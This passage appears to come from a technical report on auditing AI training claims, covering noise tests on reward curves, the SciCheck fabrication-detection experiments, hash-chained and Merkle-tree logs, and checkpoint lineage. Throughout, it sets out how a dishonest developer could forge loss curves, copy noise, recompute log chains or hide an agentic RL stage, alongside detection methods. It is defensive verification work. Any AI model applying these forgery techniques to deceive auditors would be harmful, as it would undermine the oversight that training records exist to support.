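Real rollouts are rarely independent, because GRPO has the model attempt each prompt several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation in test scores. Data noise comes from drawing an easier or harder set of questions, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. For one answer to one question, the two variances add up to the total. The same reasoning applies to a training batch. With P new prompts and G attempts at each, the variance of the mean reward is:

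V/P + (p(1 − p) − V)/(PG)

V measures how much the success rate varies from prompt to prompt. If some prompts are easy and others nearly impossible, V is large, and making more attempts at each prompt does little to reduce the noise.

The table applies this formula to a success rate of 0.4, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.3 in success rates across prompts, so V is 0.09. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real run.

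| What each logged value averages | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1,024 new prompts, one rollout each | 0.015 |
| 64 new prompts, 16 rollouts each | 0.039 |
| The same 64 prompts at every step, 16 rollouts each | 0.012 |
| The same 1,000 test prompts each time, 16 rollouts each | 0.003 |
| The 1,024-prompt curve after a 100-step moving average | 0.0015 |

An auditor who expected a scatter of 0.015 might wrongly accuse a developer whose genuine curve scattered by 0.039. Using a fixed set of prompts reduces the scatter, because it removes the data noise. Wang points out that a curve of test scores measured repeatedly on the same questions shows only prediction noise, which can fall to zero if the model always gives the same answers.

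One run can produce both kinds of curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on batches of 48 maths prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts, again with 16 answers each. Under the table's assumptions, the test curve would be about 15 times smoother than the training curve.

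Smoothing can also make honest curves look too regular. Bergsma and colleagues averaged their loss curves over 100 steps to reduce noise. *Abra* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, found the raw loss so noisy that a moving average was necessary. After a 100-step moving average, neighbouring points share 99 of their 100 values, and the differences between them shrink from 0.022 to about 0.0002. An auditor who receives only the smoothed curve can't run the noise test properly.

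To choose the right expected value, the auditor needs the number of prompts, the number of attempts per prompt, the order of the prompts and some measure of how their difficulty varies. Saved scores for individual rollouts would supply most of this. They would also allow a stricter check, because the model should rarely fail at step 210 on a prompt it nearly always solved at step 200.

A careful forger can reproduce this noise without training anything. A short script could assign each of 64 imaginary prompts a success rate, draw 16 results for each, and raise the rates gradually from step to step. Every average on the resulting curve would be arithmetically possible, and the curve would have the right amount of scatter.

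### Predicting the shape of a curve

The overall shape of a curve also depends on the settings, and several recent papers predict it. Qiu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on chess games and generated images. They divided each run's progress by its total length and rescaled the loss so that every curve ended at 1. The curves of models with about 10 million to 80 million parameters then nearly coincided, which the paper calls "collapse". When the learning rate decayed, the curves differed less between models than between runs of one model with different random seeds, for as much as the last half of training.

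Bergsma and colleagues extended the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that three things determine the shape of the rescaled curve: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the optimizer's timescale. The timescale is the share of training over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates:

τ = B/(ηλD)

B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the weights) and D the total number of training tokens. All four should appear in the configuration file or follow from it. An auditor could use the file to work out the curve's expected shape, or train a small model with the same three properties and compare its curve. Bergsma and colleagues closely predicted the curves of a 3.3-billion-parameter model from runs of 111-million-parameter models that used a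 thousandth of the computing.

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) makes similar predictions from less information. It fits a formula to runs with a few schedules and uses it to predict the loss under schedules not used in the fit. *Abra* reports that collapse also holds for diffusion models and recommends it as a check during training.

A mismatch is only a reason to ask questions. Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse onto one curve, because Meta trained them with different timescales and different amounts of data per parameter. Some of Bergsma and colleagues' own larger models departed from the common curve late in training, when the loss fell faster than expected on the training data but not on other text. These studies also cover models trained from scratch, whereas a short fine-tuning run starts from a model that has already done most of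 its learning, so its curve may look quite different.

For RL, Khatri and colleagues fit the success rate R on held-out prompts with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B (here an exponent, not a batch size) sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, closely predicted the curve over the next 50,000.

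An auditor using the formula would still be very uncertain about any particular run. The ceiling, A, can depend on small technical choices. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when results were less stable. The small coding-agent runs described earlier took only a few hundred GPU-hours each, so they might finish before the formula becomes useful, although they used different tasks and hardware.

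*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas, only one of which levels off, to the test scores of a 14-billion-parameter model during RL. Both fitted well, so an auditor can't reject a developer's curve merely because it departs from one of them.

A developer could use the same research to forge a loss curve. They could train a small model for a thousandth of the cost, stretch its loss curve to the length of the claimed run and rescale the values. The forged curve would have the expected shape and real training noise, though perhaps too much noise if the small model used smaller batches.

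### The SciCheck experiments

A loss curve gives one number per step, and recording more numbers per step might make a run harder to fake. *SciCheck* tests this idea in a setting where one scientist trains a model and a second verifies the run. Before training, the first scientist publishes a "blueprint" that fixes the data, network type, settings and procedure.

During training, the scientist's program records 15 or 16 statistics for every batch. They include the loss, the distance the weights moved, and several measures of the gradient, which is the list of numbers that tells the optimizer how to adjust each weight. One statistic, the effective signal, measures how consistently the gradient's entries point in one direction:

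η = ḡ²/(ḡ² + σ²)

Here η no longer means the learning rate. ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ their standard deviation.

The verifier trains a reference model as an example of honest training, using the same blueprint and number of steps but only 30% of the scientist's data. It then trains a neural network, called the judge, on the statistics from this run. The judge processes 30 steps at a time and flags any that seem abnormal. The verifier rejects a submitted run if the judge flags more than 30% of the run's steps or if the run's average effective signal is below 40% of the reference run's. It also rejects the run if more than 5% of the steps nearly repeat the statistics from one epoch (one pass through the data) earlier.

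The experiments used three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified simulated particle collisions, another told cats from dogs, and a third reconstructed handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, of which a quarter were honest. In the rest, dishonest scientists flipped the signs of some gradient entries, corrupted some of the training data, or fabricated part of the run. Each method affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, data or steps.

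The full system also re-ran randomly chosen parts of the training. *SciCheck* reports the system's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of dishonest runs it rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions | 0.966 | 0% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% |
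| Handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% |

The system rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data. It missed only some fabricated runs, accepting between 31% and 47% of those with a tenth of their steps missing, depending on the network, but none of those with half missing.

Nearly all of this accuracy came from re-running parts of the training. Re-running alone matched the full system on two networks and did slightly better on the third. The neural-network judge rejected almost no runs at the original settings. Adjusting the thresholds for each network raised the F1 of all the statistical checks together to between 0.43 and 0.61. With these thresholds, the checks rejected between 5% and 10% of honest runs that were not used in the adjustment.

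The effective signal was the most useful statistic because it is sensitive to sign flips. Flipping the sign of an entry doesn't change its square, so the denominator stays the same. But if a share s of the entries flip at random, the mean shrinks to about (1 − 2s) times its former value, and the effective signal to (1 − 2s)² times. Flipping 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%, well below the 40% limit.

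### Copied statistics

A developer who wants to hide a run is more likely to fabricate the record than to flip gradients, which they have little reason to do. In the fabricated runs, the scientist stopped training early and filled in the remaining steps with statistics from the last real epoch, plus a little random noise.

None of the three anomaly detectors could reliably tell these runs from honest ones. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest run, a detector gave the fabricated one the higher anomaly score at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fabricated runs used statistics copied from real training, so they had the normal patterns that the detectors check for. The judge did better on other kinds of cheating, scoring runs with corrupted data above honest ones 98% of the time for the particle network and every time for the digit network.

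This particular forgery may be slightly easier to detect than the result suggests. The forgers added noise equal to a tenth of each statistic's normal change from step to step, but the repetition check counted only steps that differed by less than about a fiftieth of that change. A looser limit would probably have exposed the copying, since honest statistics an epoch apart should differ much more than these copies did. It would not catch statistics copied from a separate honest run that the auditor had never seen, and *SciCheck* acknowledges that such a submission would pass the statistical checks.

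### Re-running random segments

The part of the system that did catch fabrication requires the scientist to save checkpoints during training and commit to them with a hash at the end of each epoch. The verifier then picks k segments of 50 steps at random, reruns each one from its saved starting weights, and compares the result with the weights the scientist saved at the end of that segment. The idea comes from proof of learning.

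If the scientist never computed a segment, its saved end weights should not match those that real training would produce. The forgers saved the same weights at the start and end of every missing segment, whereas training would have changed them. In the experiments, every wholly missing segment failed the comparison.

Suppose a share s of the segments is missing. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − s, and a fabricated run passes only if all k chosen segments are genuine. Its chance of passing is therefore at most:

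(1 − s)ᵏ

The exact chance is slightly lower because the verifier never picks the same segment twice. With ten segments, the limit is 35% when a tenth of the run is missing, and the measured rates were between 31% and 49%. When three tenths are missing, the limit is 3% and the measured rates were between 2% and 4%. When half is missing, the limit is 0.1% and the measured rate was zero.

The 49% was for the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier happened not to pick a missing segment. The other had a segment that the scientist had trained for 35 of its 50 steps, and the weights came close enough to pass.

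The formula also gives the number of segments to check. For a 95% chance of catching a run with a tenth missing, 0.9ᵏ must be at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.9 gives 28.4, so 29 segments are enough. If only 1% of a long run is false, checking 29 segments would still miss it about 75% of the time.

### Cost and limits

Verifying one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training it again, mainly because the verifier had to train the reference model. Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds for these tiny models. For the hypothetical 10,000-step fine-tuning run of a 70-billion-parameter model, 29 segments of 50 steps would be 14.5% of the training, or about 214 GPU-hours. A full reference run would take at least 1,475 GPU-hours. Since the re-run segments provided most of the accuracy, an auditor with limited compute should use it to re-run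 segments.

The bound holds only if the scientist can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. If the verifier reveals a fixed number of choices one epoch at a time, the scientist will know when the last chosen segment has passed and can safely fabricate the remaining ones. The experiments drew all the segments at the start and did not implement the public ledger meant to hold the commitments.

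A more serious gap for the declaration "no agentic RL" is that nothing shows the segments produced the submitted model. A developer could commit to checkpoints from an honest fine-tuning run and then submit a different model it had trained with agentic RL. *SciCheck* suggests checking that each segment ends with the weights that start the next one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model, but does not test this.

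The largest network had about 500,000 parameters, so the results may also change with scale. The verifier had to allow for small numerical differences between GPU calculations. For the cat-and-dog network, this allowance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment, so a large allowance could hide modest tampering. The forgers did not try to construct checkpoints that would pass when the verifier re-ran the training.

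### What the tests are good for

Conference reviewers may soon check training logs routinely. In 2026, the computer vision conference CVPR let authors upload their Weights & Biases logs, mainly to show how much computing they had used. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose that reviewers also compare the logs with each paper's results and rate them consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent. They overstate the benefit when they argue that this ensures the reported numbers come from real training, because an author can upload an invented log that agrees with the paper. But they concede that their rating would not certify that the outputs are authentic and would only make fraud "a bit harder".

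An auditor can check a curve for impossible averages and the wrong amount of noise in minutes, and these checks will expose someone who draws a plausible curve and adds random noise. A developer that simulates individual successes or copies the noise from a real run will probably pass, so a normal-looking curve should add very little to the auditor's confidence.

Noise copied from another run is easier to find if the auditor has that run. The noise in two genuine runs that used different batches should be mostly unrelated, so an auditor can compare the noise in each curve with the noise in every other curve in the developer's archive. If the noise in two curves rises and falls together step by step, the match needs an explanation, such as both runs using the same data in the same order. If the original run isn't in the archive, the auditor can probably still detect a copied loss curve by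 recalculating a few losses from the declared checkpoints and data.

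## Hash chains and append-only logs

A developer that can still edit its log when the auditor asks for it can adjust the numbers until they pass every statistical test. An append-only log should prevent this, because people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. Ordinary storage allows such changes, so designers use hashes to make them detectable. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

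### Four lines in a chain

Call the entries e₁, e₂ and so on. The log stores a hash hᵢ beside each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is a fixed starting value that everyone knows. A short log of an RL run might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 09:00, run starts, 8 responses per prompt | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) |
| e₂ | 09:10, step 1, mean reward 0.4121 | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) |
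| e₃ | 09:12, step 2, mean reward 0.4209 | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) |
| e₄ | 09:14, checkpoint saved | h₄ = H(h₃, e₄) |

To check the log, the auditor starts from h₀, computes each hash from the text and compares it with the stored one.

If someone changes "reward" to "accuracy" in e₂, the hash of the new text doesn't match h₂. If they then replace h₂ with the correct hash, the mismatch moves to e₃, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂.

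If someone removes e₂, e₃ comes straight after e₁. The auditor computes H(h₁, e₃), but the stored h₃ is H(h₂, e₃), so the two don't match. Swapping e₂ and e₃ causes the same mismatch.

Removing e₄ causes no mismatch, since the other three entries still form a valid chain. Only someone who remembers h₄, or at least knows that there were four entries, would notice.

An auditor who keeps only the 32-byte hash h₄ can detect any later change to the history it covers. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves this by working backwards. If two different logs of the same length end in the same hash, then at the last place where they differ, two different inputs must have produced the same hash. Nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. The auditor should also record the number of entries, to rule out a log of a different length.

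### Recomputing the chain

A hash chain's main weakness is that computing it requires no secret. A developer who holds the whole log can change e₂, recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, and present a chain that passes every check.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that chains records of AI-assisted decisions. In a log of 100,000 entries, recording took about 39 microseconds per entry, so a forger could rebuild the entire chain in about four seconds.

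Signatures stop an employee who can edit the log but can't use the signing key, though not the developer, which holds the key. But if an auditor already has a signed copy of the old h₄, the developer can't plausibly deny having issued it, and two different signed hashes for the same entry number are strong evidence that someone rewrote the log. Auditors can get such copies if the developer sends signed hashes to outside witnesses during training.

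### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) proposed another partial remedy, which protects old entries from someone who later takes over the logging machine. It uses a message authentication code (MAC), a hash that also depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute or check it.

Before the first entry, the logging machine shares a key A₀ with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, it extends the hash chain and computes a MAC of the new hash with the current key Aⱼ. It then derives the next key and destroys the old one:

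Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but can't compute any earlier key from it, so the intruder can delete old entries but can't write valid replacements. The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀, so it can check the whole log.

The design also reveals when someone has cut a log short. A normal log ends with a closing entry, after which the machine destroys the last key. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 900 can't add a valid closing entry, because that would require the key for entry 901, which no longer exists. Deleting the whole log doesn't hide the tampering either, because the trusted machine already has a record that the log began.

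Each entry also has its own encryption key, and the chain hashes the encrypted text. A developer could therefore let an auditor read the metrics but not the training data, and the auditor could still check that the chain was complete.

Whoever holds A₀ can compute every later key and forge the entire log. If the auditor holds A₀, the developer could claim in a dispute that the auditor wrote the incriminating entries. Digital signatures avoid this problem because people can check them without being able to forge them. Jason Holt extended the design to use them, according to an email from Kelsey that Travis H. (2006) quoted in the mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote*.

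The method is much less useful against a developer that controls the logging machine from the start, since it can copy A₀ before training begins. Suppose instead that a developer logs an RL run honestly in March and decides in September to hide it. If it destroyed the old keys, it can't rewrite the March entries. But an outsider has no good way to confirm that nobody kept a copy.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. A scheduler and an experiment tracker could do this every hour. If someone rewrote the tracker's log, the scheduler's log would still contain the old hashes. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite both logs, which is harder if other people control the scheduler.

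### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain is slow when the log is large. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of ten million entries, the developer has to supply a hash for every later entry. For a randomly chosen entry, that is five million hashes on average, or 160 megabytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a Merkle tree instead. The logging program hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. For the four-line log:

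- a₁ = H(e₁), a₂ = H(e₂), a₃ = H(e₃) and a₄ = H(e₄)
- b₁ = H(a₁, a₂) and b₂ = H(a₃, a₄)
- R = H(b₁, b₂)

R is the root, and changing any entry changes it. To prove that e₂ is in the log, the developer gives the auditor e₂, a₁ and b₂. The auditor computes a₂ from e₂, computes b₁ from a₁ and a₂, then checks that H(b₁, b₂) equals R. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't reveal the text of the other three entries.

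The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of hashes. The number of entries, ten million, is between 2²³ (8,388,608) and 2²⁴ (16,777,216), so the tree has 24 levels above the entries. The proof therefore contains at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a random event was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes as the plain calculation gives, because each also includes a path to the newest entry.

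An auditor also needs to know that the log's earlier entries haven't changed since the last visit. Suppose the auditor kept R when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The developer supplies the combined hash of the four new entries. The auditor hashes R together with that hash and compares the result with the new root. If someone altered e₂ in the meantime, the two won't match. This is a consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof. Its size also grows only with the number of levels, and a developer that has cut off the end of the log can't produce one.

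A dishonest developer could keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to a regulator and the other to a court. To detect this, the regulator and the court would have to compare their roots and ask for a consistency proof between them, which the developer couldn't provide. Crosby and Wallach therefore insist that every root must have some chance of being audited, because someone running a log who knows that nobody will check a root can tamper with the entries under it without being caught.

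A hash tree can also store a summary at each branching point, such as whether any entry below it has a certain flag. This lets a developer delete old entries and prove that none of them had the flag. For a training log, the developer might flag run starts, checkpoint hashes and corrections, and delete old routine machine readings. The same method could add up GPU-hours from every logged job, so that an auditor could check the total without reading each job's record. The flags and GPU-hours would still be only as accurate as the programs that recorded them.

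### Three logging systems for AI work

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, includes a working prototype. An engineer adds a small piece of code to a Hugging Face training script. The code records in a file when fine-tuning starts, when each epoch ends, when the script saves a checkpoint, and the results of each evaluation. Managers can add approvals and waivers to the same file from the command line. Each line contains the previous line's hash, except the first, which contains the word "GENESIS" instead.

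A verification function replays the chain and reports the number of entries and the position of the first mismatch. Replaying a bare chain does not by itself show whether anyone has truncated the log, although the paper claims it does. A file cut off after entry 900 would pass unless the auditor knew to expect more entries. The paper's design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, but the prototype's check relies on the chain.

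AuditWeave, which came out in July 2026, is for people reviewing AI-assisted decisions in fields such as auditing and finance. Its six types of event therefore include a retrieved document and a human sign-off but not a training step, though an engineer could probably adapt it to training. In Nakrani's test of 10,000 events, AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds per event, while adding plain records to a list took 0.24, so the chain made logging 93 times slower. This would still hardly matter in training, where a step usually takes seconds. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

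Nakrani also ran 2,000 tamper trials, 500 for each of four changes: editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a false one. The verifier detected all of them. The trials confirm that the software works as designed, but they are weak evidence that it would catch a capable forger. The four changes did not include cutting off the end of the log, and the forger did not recompute the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute it, and leaves the remedy, sending the latest hash to an outside service, to future work.

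*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, September 2026) applied hash chains to reinforcement learning. Liu trained small networks on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. The program chained every environment transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and logged every optimizer update with a hash of the weights before and after it. The two tasks produced about 4.3 million trace records and 14,400 optimizer records, and all the chains passed verification.

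Liu then changed one reward in a copy of a log with 100,000 decisions, and the verifier rejected the copy at the first step. This was a single test and, as in Nakrani's, nobody recomputed the chain after altering the log.

Liu's verifier also repeated the recorded actions in the simulated environment and checked that they led to exactly the same states and rewards. This check would expose many invented transitions, and it works because these environments behave identically whenever they start from the same random seed. A coding agent's sandbox may not, since commands can depend on timing or outside servers.

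### False entries in a valid chain

Liu cautions that an intact chain shows that nobody edited the record afterwards, but doesn't show that the record was true when the program wrote it. Ruling out later edits also depends on someone else having kept the last hash. Nakrani likewise assumes that the software records events honestly, and Kelsey wrote in his 2006 email that such logs work only if the machine is honest at the time of writing.

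The script behind "jolly-haze-4" could send its random numbers to a hash-chained log, and the chain would keep them intact without showing that they were random. Crosby and Wallach's design has the same gap because they assume that programs behave correctly when submitting entries. In a training cluster, those programs belong to the developer whose honesty is in question.

Like an ordinary tracker, a hash chain can't reveal a training run made with logging switched off. Such a run would be harder to hide if the scheduler added an entry to the log whenever a large job started, because any job without training entries would then need an explanation.

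If an outsider holds the hashes, a dishonest developer has to decide on any false entries early and can't change them later without being detected. It must invent a loss for step 2,001 before it knows whether the auditor will recompute that loss from a checkpoint, compare the log with power readings or ask for the training data. With an editable log, it could wait for the auditor's question and then change the number. The chain is therefore most useful when the auditor can also test the entries independently.

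### What to log and how often

A hash chain takes so little compute that the main limits are storage and the auditor's time. For example, a 250-step agentic RL run with the settings NVIDIA published for Nemotron 3 Super would generate 512 rollouts per step, each with up to 200 turns.

| Event | Entries in the run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Run starts | 1 | Job number, machines, and hashes of the configuration, code and data |
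| Training step | 250 | Metrics |
| Rollout | 128,000 | Score, and a hash of the full transcript |
| Agent's turn | Up to 25.6 million | Nothing separate |
| Checkpoint, every 50 steps | 5 | Step number and a hash of the weights |
| Run ends or resumes | 1 or more | Reason, and the last hash before any interruption |

Logging every rollout at AuditWeave's rate of 39 microseconds per entry would take about five seconds of processor time over the whole run. Logging every turn would take about 17 minutes, which is also practical, but it would add little because the hash of a rollout's transcript already covers every turn in it. With one entry per rollout, the developer would have at most an hour, the time limit for a rollout, to rewrite the transcript before logging its hash.

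Signing each entry makes logging slower. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Even at the lower speed, logging 128,000 rollouts would take only 73 seconds on hardware from 2009.

The entry for the end of a run matters because without it, a reader can't tell a finished log from one that someone cut short. A crashed run won't have this entry, so when the run resumes, its log should begin with the last hash from before the crash. The logging software could also add an entry every hour even when nothing happens, which would make a long gap visible.

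Engineers have to agree on the exact format before they hash anything, because two files with the same settings can have different hashes if one has an extra space. Liu had a similar problem with two runs whose training was identical but whose hashes differed, because the hash of each update included a counter and a label that had no effect on training. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the gradient and the weights before and after the update. This makes runs easier to compare, but someone could change the omitted fields without affecting that hash. A safer design would use one hash of the essential fields to compare runs and another of the complete entry for the chain.

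### Correcting a mistake

In a chained log, as in write-once storage, a researcher who finds a wrong setting leaves it in place and appends a correction. Suppose e₁ should have given 16 responses per prompt instead of 8. The correction might read:

Entry e₅, made by J. Smith at 11:30, corrects e₁. The run used 16 responses per prompt, not 8, because the script ignored the configuration file (console output, line 212).

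The tracker can then show 16 on its normal page, with a link to the original entry. AuditWeave already lets each event link to earlier ones, so a correction could link to the entry it corrects. A similar entry can mark a failed section of a curve as invalid.

A developer can append a false correction that relabels an RL run as fine-tuning, but the original entry stays in the log, so the auditor can see both versions and when each was added. A correction made an hour after the run started and supported by console output is probably routine. A correction that removes a reward function the week after the auditor asked for the log needs much better evidence.

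Sometimes logged text must be deleted, for instance when a script has recorded a password or someone's medical record. Deleting the entry would break the chain. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate file and putting only its hash in the chain. They can then delete the text, leave the hash and append an entry that explains the deletion. The program should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could recover a short password by hashing likely guesses until one matched. An auditor can no longer read the deleted text but can still see that an entry existed, who deleted its text and what reason they gave.

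## Checkpoint lineage: linking model weights to training runs

A checkpoint lineage is a graph in which each node is a checkpoint and each edge is an operation that made one checkpoint from another. It records how one checkpoint turned into the next and whether any of them became the released model, which a hash-chained log can leave unclear even if it holds the hash of every checkpoint.

Most edges in the lineage graph are training runs or parts of them. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL each start from one set of weights and end with another. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, so the child has more than one parent. Pruning removes weights. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model uses less memory. Distilling trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher.

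A student model can learn from a teacher's outputs without inheriting its weights, so a lineage graph that traced only weights would leave the teacher out. An auditor looking for agentic RL needs the graph to link the student to its teacher, because a developer could train the teacher by RL and release only the student.

### What to record for each edge

A training edge needs at least six entries.

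| Entry | What it covers | What the developer could misstate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent hash | Weights and optimizer state at the start | The starting model |
| Child hash | Weights and optimizer state at the end | The result |
| Configuration hash | Settings, random seed, loss or reward function | The training method |
| Data-order hash | Every batch in order of use, including rollouts in RL | The training data |
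| Code version | Training program and libraries | Changes that the settings don't show |
| Job number | The scheduler's entry for the run | The machines and hours |

A merge should list every parent and its share in the average. A distilling edge also needs the teacher's hash.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes putting most of this into one Merkle tree with a signed root. For each checkpoint, the tree covers the number of steps so far, the weights, the optimizer's state where the method needs it, and the index numbers of the training examples used before the next checkpoint. If an auditor asks about the edge between two checkpoints, the developer has to reveal only the data for that edge. The tree doesn't include a job number, so an auditor would have to match it to the scheduler's records in some other way.

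Berghoff also describes a form of cheating that the hashes don't prevent, in which a developer claims that an edge took 1,000 steps when it took many more, and uses the extra steps to train on undeclared data. The auditor could focus on edges where the weights changed unusually far, but the developer could spread the change out by falsifying neighbouring checkpoints. The auditor could be certain only by repeating the training for that edge. A check with less computation is to use the job number to look up the machine time used, which extra steps would increase.

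### How a hidden RL stage would show

Suppose a developer declares the first of these lineages, but the second is what happened:

```
Declared:  W0 --pretraining--> B --fine-tuning--> T --quantising--> Q
Actual:    W0 --pretraining--> B --fine-tuning--> T --agentic RL--> R --quantising--> Q
```

W0 is the random starting point, B the base model, T the fine-tuned tool and Q the quantised release. R is the model after the hidden stage.

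If the developer deletes only the record of the RL edge, the quantising record still gives R's hash as the parent, but no remaining record has R as its child, so the auditor sees a missing parent. The developer could rewrite the quantising record to name T instead. But quantising needs far less compute than training and usually gives the same result each time, so the auditor can quantise T and compare hashes. The result won't match Q, so the declared operation doesn't explain how T became Q.

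The auditor should insist on an exact match here. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record for quantising that includes the hashes of both models and of the quantising tool, together with the largest error in each layer. Verifiers would reject models whose errors were too large. In the example record, the largest error is 0.0012. An RL stage could change the weights by less than that. NVIDIA's software-engineering RL used a learning rate of one millionth, and Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so 250 steps would move a weight by about 0.00025 at most. (The example also fails a simple arithmetic check. Its mean squared error of 0.00003 implies a typical error of about 0.0055, which can't be larger than the maximum.)

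A more careful developer would hide the RL inside a training edge by claiming that supervised fine-tuning turned B directly into R. The size of the weight change would then be little help, because at an assumed learning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could move a weight by up to 0.1, or 400 times as far as the RL. The auditor would have to compare the job records or re-run part of the edge.

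### The continuity rule

Training runs usually consist of several segments, because jobs crash or reach their time limits. For segments 1 to n, the lineage is continuous if:

start(i + 1) = end(i), for every i from 1 to n − 1

end(n) = deployed model

Each term is a hash. The hashes that link segments should cover the optimizer's state as well as the weights, because both affect later training. The deployed model has no optimizer state, so the last comparison needs a separate hash of the weights alone. In a graph with merges, every parent hash must appear as the child hash of another record. The only exceptions are random starting weights and outside models, whose hashes the auditor should get from whoever made them.

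A developer can replace the model between segments if nobody checks that each segment starts from the previous segment's final weights. Suppose it divides a fine-tuning run into ten segments and starts the seventh from R, the RL-trained model, instead of from the end of the sixth. Every segment is real training on the declared data, so each would pass if the auditor re-ran it from the starting weights the developer supplied. The auditor would find the replacement by comparing the final weights of the sixth segment with the starting weights of the seventh.

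Without the final comparison, the whole lineage can be genuine but belong to a different model. The *SciCheck* experiments had this gap. The developer can also present R as a base model it obtained elsewhere if nobody checks the starting point.

A developer could also substitute a different model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the serving program loads alongside the main model. If the developer trained the adapter by agentic RL and left the main model untouched, the main model's hash would still match. The final hash should therefore cover every file of weights that the serving program loads. Proving which files a remote server has loaded requires evidence from the hardware.

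Developers have their own reasons to verify that a training run resumes from the checkpoint it saved. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast on open-source security, Mihai Maruseac describes interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint. The job restarted from the damaged checkpoint and produced a less accurate model. A program that compared the checkpoint's hash with the recorded one before restarting would have found a mismatch and stopped.

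### Different files with the same weights

In a large run, each machine usually saves its own part of the checkpoint. If the run resumes on 128 GPUs instead of 256, the software may divide the same weights into different files, which changes the file hashes. Converting a checkpoint from PyTorch's format to the safetensors format also changes the hashes without changing the weights. An auditor who compares file hashes could mistake either change for a break in the lineage.

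Sharif hashes tensors instead of files. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer. The program hashes each tensor in a fixed order and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, so the root hash doesn't depend on how the software divided the weights into files. It should also hash each tensor's name, shape and number format, because the same bytes can represent different weights in another format. A conversion that rounds the weights, for example from 32 bits to 16, produces a different model and needs its own edge in the lineage graph.

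### What a full checkpoint takes up

Training with Adam often uses 16-bit weights for speed and keeps a more precise 32-bit copy for the updates. Adam also stores two running averages for each weight.

| Saved values | Bytes per weight | 70 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| 32-bit copy | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Average of the gradient | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
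| Average of the squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | 14 TB |

Some programs leave out the 16-bit weights, which they can recompute from the 32-bit copy.

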